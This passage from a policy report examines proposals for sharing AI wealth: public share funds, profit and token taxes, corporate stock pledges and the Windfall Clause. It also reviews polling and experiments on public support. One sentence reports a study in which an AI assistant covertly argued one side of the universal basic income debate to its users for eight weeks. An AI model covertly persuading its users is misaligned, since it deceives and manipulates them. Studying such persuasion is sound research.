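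The government could put shares directly into people's accounts. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman had envisioned a mix of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are tax-deferred investment accounts for American children. The accounts opened on 4 July, with a $1,000 government contribution for babies born from 2025 to 2028, and private donors can add to them. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts* describes a plan by SpaceX's president to give one share, worth about $162, to each of some 2 million children. Elon Musk, who runs the company, later promised a share to every child in the country. Because SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, these gifts would spread some AI wealth, but only once and only to children.

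Shares in personal accounts are more secure than a dividend from a fund. A government can reduce next year's dividend by passing a smaller budget, but it would have to confiscate people's property to take back shares it has already given them. But the accounts would do little for an adult who loses a job next year unless the government opened them to adults and allowed early withdrawals. In a policy paper that Axios cites, Anthropic proposed universal accounts that would give priority to people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

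### Taxes on profits and on AI use

In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, then policy chief to South Korea's president, suggested on social media that the government use the extra tax revenue from the AI boom to pay everyone an "AI dividend". *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the proposal.

Kim's idea would not necessarily require a new tax. Existing taxes bring in more when companies' profits rise, and the government could distribute the extra revenue. But that revenue would last only as long as the boom, and other ministries would want it too. The government would also have to estimate how much revenue AI had added to what it would have collected anyway.

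凤凰网 also objects that the leading AI developers make little or no profit. OpenAI reportedly made a loss in the third quarter of 2026, so a tax on that quarter's profits would have raised nothing from it. Earlier in the year, Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* put OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at roughly $14 billion. Even when such a company becomes profitable, tax laws commonly let it subtract past losses from its taxable profit. Investors nevertheless valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a levy paid in shares could raise a large amount from a company with no profits to tax.

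A profits tax works better on companies that sell equipment to AI developers than on the developers themselves. If OpenAI loses money because it spends heavily on computing, part of that spending becomes profit for chipmakers. South Korea's largest AI businesses make memory chips, so Kim's proposal suited South Korea better than it would suit a country whose AI companies mainly develop models.

A token tax would also raise money from unprofitable companies, because it depends on how much people use AI. Axios mentions a tax on all tokens as an alternative to public shareholding, and 凤凰网 associates the idea with the investment firm Bridgewater. If households and businesses spent $300 billion a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise $30 billion, or about $88 for each American. As with a carbon tax, companies could pass the cost on to their customers.

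The effect of a token tax depends heavily on whether the government taxes the number of tokens or the money people spend on them. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1. If technical progress cuts the price to $1, a fixed tax doubles it to $2, while a 10 percent tax adds only ten cents. A fixed tax raises the same revenue per token when prices fall, but it could discourage cheap and useful applications. Developers could also reduce their bill under a fixed tax by redesigning their models to fit more text into each token.

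The government could also wait to pay the dividend until job losses passed set thresholds. For example, it might pay everyone $100 a month once the share of working-age people with jobs had fallen by two percentage points, and $300 a month once it had fallen by five. This would save money while most people still had wages and provide help when they needed it. But paying 340 million people $100 a month would cost $408 billion a year, almost 14 times what the tax in the example would raise. Funding it would require an enormous increase in spending on AI or a much higher tax rate.

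Legislators would also have to define which job losses count. A threshold based on total employment would be simple to check, but recessions unrelated to AI could also trigger it. Officials and companies could argue over a threshold that counted only jobs lost to AI, because no official record shows which jobs AI has replaced. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence, as of July 2026, of widespread labour market disruption that it could attribute to AI, so a dividend with the stricter threshold would probably not have started.

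The government could build up a reserve by collecting the tax before paying the dividend, but until the dividend started, people would see higher prices and no payment. Without abolishing the scheme, a later government could use the reserve for something else or raise the thresholds so that the dividend never began.

### Pledges and gifts

Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because few people expect profits on that scale, and companies may be more willing to make it before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

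Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year. A company might promise 1 percent of any profits between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, and 20 percent of anything above that. The table shows what it would owe.

| Yearly profit | Donation | Per person, 340 million Americans | Per person, 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $11 | less than $1 |
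| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $502 | $21 |

A pledge of this kind insures people against a future in which one company earns an unprecedented share of the world's income. It would not help people who lose their jobs while AI profits are large but below that level, or are spread across many companies. A company might also avoid paying by spending more on research, or by moving its most profitable business to a firm that had not signed.

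On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund for public benefit, subject to stockholders' approval. The gift does not depend on future profits. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a set baseline. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions the effects of AI on workers as one possible use of the fund. It says the fund might give money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", but does not promise a universal dividend.

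Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that this commitment and other pledges, including those of Anthropic's founders and employees, would together direct about 20 percent of the company's shares to the "public good". Even the full 20 percent would not produce a payment to everyone unless the people who control the shares chose to make one.

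Critics object that companies can stop giving when it no longer suits them. Fortune (2026) points out that a small gift of shares before a company goes public costs relatively little and wins political goodwill while the public is worried about jobs. Some investors told Axios that the OpenAI offer read like a "PR stunt". A company's motives affect how long it is likely to keep giving, though they may not matter much to the people who receive the money.

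The risk that a company will withdraw its gift depends on how much control of the shares it has given up. OpenAI could not simply take back shares it had transferred outright to the Treasury, but in 2026 it had only offered them. Anthropic's arrangement gives the public less control than an outright transfer would, because the company wholly owns the entity that will hold the shares. Anthropic chose that structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, but as a result nobody outside the company has an obvious right to demand a payment.

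A compulsory levy would only partly solve this problem. The companies could not withdraw from it, but they could lobby a later legislature to repeal it.

### A government that regulates companies it partly owns

Tom's Hardware reported that Altman's offer became public days after the US government delayed the release of an OpenAI model. The White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial reason to allow those releases. In his newsletter, Morin (2026) argues that ethics rules in other regulated industries exist to prevent this kind of transfer from a company to its regulator.

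The money at stake for each person depends on the scheme. With a 4 percent payout, a new safety rule that reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cut each person's annual payment by $82 under the Sanders fund and by 50 cents under a fund holding 5 percent of OpenAI. Only the larger fund would give most voters a noticeable reason to resist the rule. Officials could still have a conflict of interest with the smaller fund if they wanted credit for a rising share price or felt they owed the company a favour.

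A stake in a single company could also give that company an advantage over its competitors. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud computing company io.net, told Axios that the deal would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval". If every large developer gave the same percentage, as Altman proposed, the government would have less reason to prefer one of them but just as much reason to protect the industry as a whole.

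Supporters of public stakes can point to Intel. The government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker in August 2025, and by July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios, though other chip shares had also risen strongly. The gain is good for taxpayers, but it does not show whether the government can regulate a company impartially while owning part of it, particularly since Intel does not need the government's permission to release AI models.

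The Sanders bill would put the shares under a separate commission to limit the conflict. Its members could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would have to publish how they voted and could not use their votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies.

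These rules protect the commission better than they protect Congress. The same legislators who write AI safety laws would decide how to spend $350 billion a year that depended on AI share prices. Sanders, though, sees public ownership as a way to regulate AI and wants the commission to be able to slow its development. The commission's directors could try to do this without a new law. Whether they would do so at the expense of the dividend would depend on who appointed them and how much voters relied on the money.

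Taxes can create a similar conflict, because a government that depends on a token tax loses revenue when it restricts AI use. But the tax does not give the government votes at shareholders' meetings or a company's share price to defend.

### The effect on investment

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Other critics told The Center Square that the plan would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

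Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if people in the United States continued to manage and control it, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. These rules would make it harder for existing companies to escape the tax, but they would not stop investors from backing a new company in another country.

A truly one-time tax on existing shares need not discourage much investment, because the companies have already spent the money that created those shares' value. But the Sanders tax would continue. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. The table shows what would happen if a company worth $100 billion had already paid the tax and then sold $10 billion of new shares, raising its value by that amount.

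| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| Public fund's half | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| New investors' shares | $0 | $10 billion |
| Earlier private owners' shares | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The earlier private owners would lose $5 billion. They would avoid a loss only if the $10 billion investment raised the company's value by at least $20 billion, compared with $10 billion without the tax. The company could borrow or use its own profits instead, but many young companies have no profits and cannot borrow on that scale. AI companies also need unusually large amounts of capital. The Congressional Research Service cites a projection that AI-related investment in the United States would reach close to $600 billion in 2026.

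Sanders could fix much of this by letting the Treasury's percentage fall when a company raised new money. The public would then own a shrinking share of companies that kept selling stock, but those companies would have less reason to avoid useful investments. Investors in younger companies would still expect to lose half their stake when sales passed $200 million. They might also worry that Congress would impose another "one-time" tax.

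A 5 percent gift would be far easier for investors to absorb, since they would keep 95 percent of the company. A larger dividend generally brings a greater risk to investment. The Congressional Research Service also expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge a compulsory transfer in court on constitutional grounds.

### A dividend that depends on one industry

Sanders's office responds to fears of an AI crash by saying that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would not lose money spent on the shares, because it would receive them as tax. But a crash would reduce the dividends people were expecting, and if Congress had used the fund to pay for health care or education, it would have to cut those services or find the money elsewhere.

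The payments could fall quickly because the Sanders bill bases each year's payout on the fund's average value over that year alone. Alaska limits its fund's annual withdrawals using a five-year average. If AI share prices halved at the start of a year and did not recover, a 5 percent payout would fall from about $1,030 per person to $515 that year. With a five-year average, it would fall only to about $925 in the first year. Congress could adopt the longer average without changing the rest of the scheme, though the fund would then pay out a larger share of its remaining value during a long slump.

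A fund could also reduce the risk by owning companies outside AI, as OpenAI's plan suggests, though a fund that received only AI shares would have to sell some of them first. Diversifying across the stock market would help less than it once did. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies with substantial AI businesses make up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

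There is still a case for keeping the AI shares as the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe, since the shares should gain value just as people lose wages. But the insurance would fail if AI replaced workers without making its developers rich. Competition could push the price of AI so low that most of the gains went to the businesses and consumers who used it, as higher profits and cheaper goods. People who lost their jobs would then hold shares in companies with little profit to pay them. A broader fund, or taxes that reached the rest of the economy, would protect them better in that case than a large stake in the developers alone.

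## What surveys find about support for sharing AI gains

In three recent American polls, between 65 and 71 percent of respondents supported giving the public a share of AI companies' wealth. Dividends usually get less support when pollsters also ask about jobs, training or public services. The questions tend to leave out what a scheme might cost respondents.

### Two-thirds say yes

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults from 18 to 29 June 2026, starting on the day Bernie Sanders introduced his bill to put half the shares of the largest AI companies in a public fund. Verasight randomly assigned each respondent one of two versions of a question about the transfer. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 percent supported it when the question did not mention Sanders and 64 percent when it did.

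Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* quotes the version with Sanders's name, which was whether people supported or opposed legislation that would "require" AI companies to hand over half of their shares to a fund "owned by the American public". Each version went to about half the sample, so the five-point difference between them has a margin of error of just over five points and could be due to chance. The share who "strongly" supported the plan was three points higher when the question named Sanders, but that difference is also too small to support a conclusion.

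Two other organisations found similar support with different questions. Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI policy, reports in *AI Governance* that in spring 2026, 71 percent of Americans backed a sovereign wealth fund that would share AI-generated wealth with the public. Just Capital, a non-profit that ranks companies on their treatment of workers and the public, reports in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* that 65 percent thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate, rising to 78 to 80 percent among people aged 25 to 44. Just Capital announced this in a newsletter without the sample size or the exact question, so the figure deserves less weight than Verasight's.

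Verasight asked who should own the shares and did not mention a payment. Some respondents may have imagined a yearly cheque, and others better public services or a say in how the companies behave. Just Capital's question comes closer to measuring support for a dividend.

### Choosing from a list

Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a survey from earlier that June, which asked a separate sample of 1,000 adults about a dividend. Respondents saw seven ideas and selected every one they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt.

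| Idea | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centres and pay the revenue to all Americans as an AI dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers, for "optimal and safe AI use" | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks and other incentives for data centres | 35.9% |
| Make student loan repayments depend on employment and income | 24.5% |
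| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend came first, but with a margin of error of about three points it was practically level with the next three ideas.

The 39.9 percent figure is consistent with the 69 percent in the other survey because the two surveys gave people different tasks. The percentages in the table add up to about 200, so the average respondent ticked only about two boxes. Someone who likes the dividend, retraining and easier unemployment benefits would say yes to all three if asked about each one separately but, when given a list, might tick only the two that seem most urgent. An empty box can mean opposition, indifference, or that something else on the list seemed more important.

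It is also easy to agree to a proposal when it is considered on its own. In Fathom's survey, each workforce policy had majority support, including some that few people are likely to have heard of. Fathom concluded that people wanted the government to do something about disruption from AI but had no strong preference for any one mechanism.

The two Verasight surveys also asked about different policies, one that would transfer half the shares of AI companies and one that would tax AI companies and data centres and pay out the money. That probably explains some of the gap, but Fathom also found 71 percent support for a fund when it asked about one directly, so the form of the question probably matters more. The 69 percent is a rough estimate of how many people would accept public ownership before hearing any objections. The 39.9 percent is a better guide to how many would ask for a dividend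 themselves, though fewer would probably write to a member of Congress, since that takes much more effort than ticking a box.

### A dividend against jobs, training and services

The polling group Data for Progress asked voters about a tax on AI companies that would pay for one of several programmes.

| Use of the tax | Support |
|---|---|
| Job training for displaced workers | 74% |
| A job creation programme | 74% |
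| Expanded unemployment insurance | 70% |
| Universal basic income | 59% |

AI companies would pay in every case, so the 15-point gap in support between training and basic income mainly reflects what people think of the programmes. Fathom found a similar gap, with 84 percent supporting retraining and 71 percent supporting the wealth fund.

The dividend may have done better on Verasight's list because of how the options were worded. Verasight's retraining option was for all workers and was meant to help them use AI well, whereas Data for Progress described training for people who had lost their jobs. Verasight's dividend option also included a tax on data centres, which are unpopular, so some people may have chosen it for the tax.

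A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, meant to cover at least basic needs. It is a kind of dividend, but much larger than those the AI proposals of 2026 would provide. One recent survey item asked about $1,500 a month for every adult citizen, or $18,000 a year. Even the Sanders fund, at the valuation his office used, would pay only about $1,030. Some people who reject a basic income because it is expensive, or because they fear it would discourage work, might not object to $1,030.

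This also makes it hard to apply polls that ask people to choose between guaranteed jobs and a guaranteed income. In one such poll, the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries for its *Built on Shared Knowledge*. TIME covered the results in April 2026 in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI*. Asked to imagine that AI handled most tasks, 52 percent of respondents preferred a society with guaranteed jobs, 39 percent preferred one with a guaranteed income, and 9 percent had no preference. In North America, 47 percent preferred guaranteed jobs and 41 percent preferred a guaranteed income.

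The jobs in that question came with shorter hours and better conditions, which somewhat favoured them in the comparison. People who chose them mostly wrote about purpose, identity and social contact. An AI dividend of a few hundred dollars would not force anyone to give those up, because people would receive it on top of their wages.

Americans gave similar answers when the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 of them about a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work (Ramamurti, *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*). Asked who should own the machines, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share, and even more wanted the companies' profits shared with the public. But as a response to job loss, they preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. Many people apparently like the idea of owning a share of AI but do not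 want the income from it to replace work.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay. Fortune (2026) lists it among the proposals that workers supported in a poll by the Milken Institute and Harris, and reports that workers wanted help with the transition more than "a check to sit it out".

A basic income may be more popular when a poll names someone else to pay for it. In a poll by Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, 62 percent of voters supported taxing technology companies to provide one, according to an opinion piece in The Western Journal that criticized the idea. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that only 24 percent of officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 thought a basic income would be a beneficial response to AI, while 58 percent disagreed. It was the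 only AI policy in the survey that a majority opposed. The gap between the two polls cannot be attributed to wording alone, because officials are not typical voters and have more reason to think about budgets.

### Cash, services and the reason for sharing

Support for cash can vary widely between questions in the same survey. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked people what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services such as health care and housing, and 10 percent chose cash. But when it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services.

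The organisation suspects that people want services but don't trust governments to provide them. More than half of respondents distrusted their own government, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI wealth fund. This explanation is plausible, but the questions also differed in who would pay. People may expect their own government to run hospitals and schools but see little reason for a distant global fund to do so.

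If the money was limited, 55 percent of respondents would rather give more to fewer people in genuine need than give less to more people. That is an argument for a means-tested benefit, paid only to people below a certain income.

When asked why AI's benefits should be shared, 46 percent of respondents said AI was built on shared human knowledge, 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent said companies had trained AI on people's personal data without consent. Sanders's argument that AI is a public resource therefore seems to have broader appeal than the idea that companies owe each person for their data. In Europe, though, compensation for lost jobs was narrowly the most common reason, and half of respondents in the Middle East and North Africa chose it.

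The Collective Intelligence Project does not present the survey as a representative poll. Participants came from the online research platform Prolific, two-thirds were under 35, and 98 percent encountered AI at least weekly. Comparing answers to the two cash questions is still informative because the same people answered both.

### Telling people what AI may do to jobs

Experiments by several teams have found that learning more about job losses from AI has little effect on people's support for redistribution, although it changes what they worry about and sometimes makes them more willing to see governments act. Supporters of AI dividends often expect demand for them to grow as people learn that AI threatens jobs, but these experiments offer little evidence of that.

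The largest of these experiments had 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants received a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group received nothing. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

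In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows how the statements changed the answers, in percentage points.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gave job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

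The pessimistic statement clearly made people think about lost jobs, but it did not raise support for redistribution more than the other statements did. Participants could choose any number of nine policies, and the researchers grouped a universal income with higher minimum wages, higher unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour. Support for this group rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, and by about the same amount each time, so bad news about jobs was probably not the cause. Simply reading about the subject may have led people to choose more policies. A tax on robots, however, was more popular after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

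About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. This sample was probably large enough to detect the original 6.7-point effect if it had fully persisted, but it could easily have been too small to detect an effect half that size.

The effects may have been small partly because most people already expected bad news. In the control group, 66 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. The optimistic and pessimistic statements each mainly affected people who had held the opposite view. These participants were fairly willing to listen to the other side, whereas in France most people who expected to lose from a carbon dividend had refused to believe they would gain.

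People who express support in a survey may not act on it. About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only around 3 percent did so when they got the link at the end of the survey.

Other researchers have tried more personal or more urgent information. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for traditional redistribution. In a study of 2,440 US adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied whether people read that "transformative AI" could arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully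 change their support for retraining or a basic income.

Using AI seems to affect people differently from reading about it. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) asked 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email, compare two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

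The people who used it were no more afraid of losing their own jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a threat or to want the government to limit it. Yet they were more likely to say the government should provide training for everyone who wants it. Men's average support for training rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's did not change. Support for guaranteeing jobs and helping the unemployed also rose, but both effects were only marginally significant.

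Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people saw AI as useful to themselves but worried about its effects on others. They proposed this explanation as an alternative to their preregistered hypotheses, so it still needs its own test. The ChatGPT available then was also far weaker than the AI systems of 2026, and these newer systems may make people more worried about their own jobs.

Self-interest may even reduce some workers' support for redistribution. Lall finds that people in Western Europe whose occupations are more exposed to AI tend to support redistribution less. Such jobs are often well paid, and some of these workers may expect AI to make them more productive.

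Repeated persuasion has not changed opinions much more than a single message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI assistant that covertly argued one side of the debate on universal basic income. Weekly surveys, which included a question about guaranteeing every American enough for shelter, health care and food, showed little change in opinion.

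Nearly all these experiments were about what might happen to jobs, but the case for a dividend depends at least as much on who receives the profits. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan for an experiment on this at Cornell University. They would tell half of about 1,500 participants that AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. They would then ask participants about wealth inequality and taxes on capital. If this information raises support more than warnings about jobs have, campaigners may have been emphasising less persuasive facts.

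### What the questions leave out

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* argues that redistribution tends to be more popular in the abstract than in its details, and that Verasight's question mentioned no trade-offs. It also suggests that asking whether companies should be "forced" to give up shares would affect the answers, but the question used the milder word "require".

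Many Americans own shares in technology companies through their pensions and would bear part of the cost, though a respondent could easily suppose that only AI companies and billionaires would pay. Someone with $50,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has more than $20,000 of it in eight large companies with substantial AI businesses. If a quarter of those companies' value came from AI, the Sanders transfer would reduce the person's savings by about $2,500, more than two years of the $1,030 dividend. People without savings would lose nothing this way, though they might pay more for AI products if the companies raised prices.

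The French carbon survey, in which respondents were told how much more they would pay for fuel, suggests that even a brief mention of costs can greatly reduce support. The loss might be smaller for an AI levy because it would be harder to notice than a petrol tax.

The size of the payment could also affect support. If the public owned 5 percent of the companies covered by the Sanders bill instead of half, the $1,030 dividend would shrink to about $103 a year. Some people who like the general idea might think that too small to bother with. HCAMag's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* connects the Verasight result with the Sanders bill, but the survey question gave respondents no payment amount.

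Verasight's respondents also did not hear opponents' arguments. Fathom's survey gives some idea of which objections would reduce support. Support for making AI companies accountable barely changed, at 87 percent, when the question added that this might create liability risks. Opinion split when the question involved American leadership. Eighty-three percent wanted to slow the development of human-level AI until people understood the risks better, but only 49 percent preferred international coordination to the United States keeping full control, while 41 percent preferred US control. Critics of the Sanders plan already say it would drive AI companies abroad, and this split suggests that argument may be effective.

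Blue Rose Research asked a similar question: should the government help workers who lose their jobs to AI, or give technology companies incentives to keep America ahead? Nearly 60 percent chose helping workers, according to Gizmodo. However, the question described the incentives as good for American competitiveness "even if" companies profited while eliminating jobs, and few real opponents of redistribution would describe their position that way. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, calls the survey "a Democratic Party messaging document" and points out that it aimed partly to find language that increases support for Democrats. This is a reason to be wary of the wording, though it does not make the answers false.

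Some AI policies have public support even after people hear the arguments against them. In a University of Maryland survey that presented both sides before asking for opinions, 80 percent of respondents wanted labels on all publicly shared deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. But labels cost most people nothing and take nobody's property, so a levy would be a much harder test of public support.

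A study in Japan, *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, will ask a panel about equal benefits or consumption tax cuts that the government would pay for with higher taxes later. Researchers will first tell a random half of the panel what share of workers have jobs that are highly exposed to AI. They plan to repeat the questions in early 2027 without giving the information again, which should show whether any effect lasts.

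### Differences between the parties

Democrats are generally more worried about AI than Republicans and more willing to regulate it, but the gap is small compared with the one on carbon pricing. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed much the same group of people about AI twice in 2026. The table uses figures from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

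| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February to March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| | June to July | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | February to March | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| | June to July | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| AI will be bad for jobs | June to July | 66% | 50% | 16 points |

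Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation each time they were asked. Opposition to data centres rose quickly, and at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats. The gaps between the parties changed too little to show that the parties are converging, but there is no sign here that they are moving apart.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on some concerns about AI than on others. Among employed people in the spring survey, half of Democrats and about a third of Republicans worried about losing their own jobs or hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans in late 2025 about job losses from AI more generally and found a much smaller gap, with 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans concerned. Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees AI, but YouGov carried out the survey, and the results were unflattering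 to the industry, with only 15 percent of respondents trusting AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

Democrats and Republicans differ by about the same amount on sharing the gains. In Just Capital's poll, 75 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans thought everyone should benefit financially. In Verasight's poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans supported the transfer of shares when the question did not name Sanders. By comparison, when Canada introduced its carbon rebate, the gap between Liberal and Conservative supporters was 43 points in Ontario and larger in Saskatchewan by the panel's last survey.

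Independents' answers are less consistent. They were the least supportive group in Just Capital's poll, at 57 percent, but in Verasight's poll their support was 77 percent, much closer to that of Democrats. Verasight's party figures are also higher than expected given its overall figure of 69 percent, unless Republicans made up close to half of the sample or people outside these three groups were much less supportive. The exact size of each party gap is therefore uncertain.

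Voters also disagree about the form sharing should take. Blue Rose Research found that consistent Democratic voters leaned towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and people who had not voted preferred a jobs guarantee, according to Ramamurti. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, the people who brought up a basic income in response to an open question about work were mostly younger voters and Democrats. A dividend that people saw as a basic income might therefore divide the parties more than one they saw as a return on shares.

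Politicians could also widen the gap by taking sides. Republican support for the share transfer was 59 percent without Sanders's name and 48 percent with it. If Republicans were a third of Verasight's sample, the margin of error for that 11-point difference is about ten points, so the difference is probably real but could be much smaller. Nearly half of Republicans still supported the plan when told it came from Sanders, a democratic socialist. Donald Trump had spoken in favour of public stakes in AI companies that same month, and his name might have raised Republican support.

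Many people's opinions on AI are still unsettled. When Annenberg compared the same people's answers four months apart, the correlations for four general questions about AI ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that people's relative positions had not changed. AI has also not been a major political issue for most voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year.

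## How far the carbon cases carry over to AI schemes

An AI dividend would pay people much as the carbon schemes did, but different payers would fund it. The table compares three AI designs with five schemes that paid people. It leaves out France, which never paid a dividend. The amounts for the AI designs assume a 10 percent tax on $300 billion of AI spending, the Sanders fund at its estimated $7 trillion, and a gift of 5 percent of OpenAI.

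| Scheme | Does the voter see the levy? | Does the voter see the payment? | Size | Party ownership | Rival claims on the money | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | On heating oil bills, not at the pump | Barely, as an insurance discount | About CHF 62 per person in 2026 | No single party | Building renovation, new technology | Ordinary law, which voters can defend by referendum |
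| Canada | At every fill-up | Partly, as a deposit with an unclear name until 2024 | CAN$760 to CAN$1,800 for a family of four in 2024-25 | Liberals | Few | Ordinary law |
| Austria | In fuel prices | Yes, as a yearly transfer | €145 to €290 per adult in 2024 | Mainly the Greens | The whole budget | Ordinary law, with no link between tax and payment |
| Alaska | Residents pay none | Yes, once a year | $1,000 to $3,284 per person, 2022 to 2025 | No single party | Schools and other state services | The constitution protects the fund but not the dividend |
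| Mongolia | Residents paid none | Yes, in cash | About $17 a month per person in 2011 | Both main parties | Debt, tuition, housing | Ordinary law |
| AI usage tax with a dividend | Only if bills or prices show it | Yes, if it comes as a labelled deposit | $88 per person a year | Open | Job programmes, the general budget | Ordinary law |
| Stock-funded public fund | Mostly no, though savers lose some share value | Yes, if it comes as a labelled deposit | $820 to $1,030 per person a year | Sanders, though Trump has backed smaller stakes | Health care, housing, education | The Treasury owns the shares, but Congress must vote the payment |
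| Voluntary company pledge | There is none | Only if the company pays everyone | $5 per person a year | The company, not a party | Charities and other causes | The company's own commitment |

The Alaskan amounts come from the Sanders bill, published by the Office of Senator Sanders. The bill cites the state's dividend as a precedent, and according to its figures, the payment fell by 70 percent in three years.

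A usage tax with a dividend is close to the Canadian and Austrian schemes, because customers may end up paying the levy and the dividend comes out of each year's revenue. The stock-funded design is more like Alaska's fund. A company pledge has no real counterpart among the five schemes, since no government collects the money. Carbon rebates are therefore a much better guide to a usage tax than to the other two designs.

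### Taxes on companies and who ends up paying them

Governments would collect an AI levy from companies, and voters tend to prefer taxing companies to paying a tax themselves, even when taxing companies costs them more.

Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Are We Taxing Ourselves?*, tested this preference in a laboratory market where groups of five buyers traded with computer-run sellers. After several rounds, the buyers learned that the market needed a tax and that nobody would get the revenue back. They could vote for a tax of 25 points per unit on themselves or a higher one on the sellers. The sellers' tax always left buyers worse off, because it was higher and prices rose to cover part of it. Buyers still chose it in two out of three votes. The median voter accepted a rate about 6.4 points higher to avoid paying the tax directly, and this choice cost voters about a fifth of their income.

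Letting the buyers discuss the choice before voting did not help, and mostly pushed groups further towards their initial beliefs. Experience helped, as buyers who had lived under a sellers' tax tended to vote against it later. Clear information about what such taxes had done in other markets also cut voters' willingness to impose them by about 80 percent.

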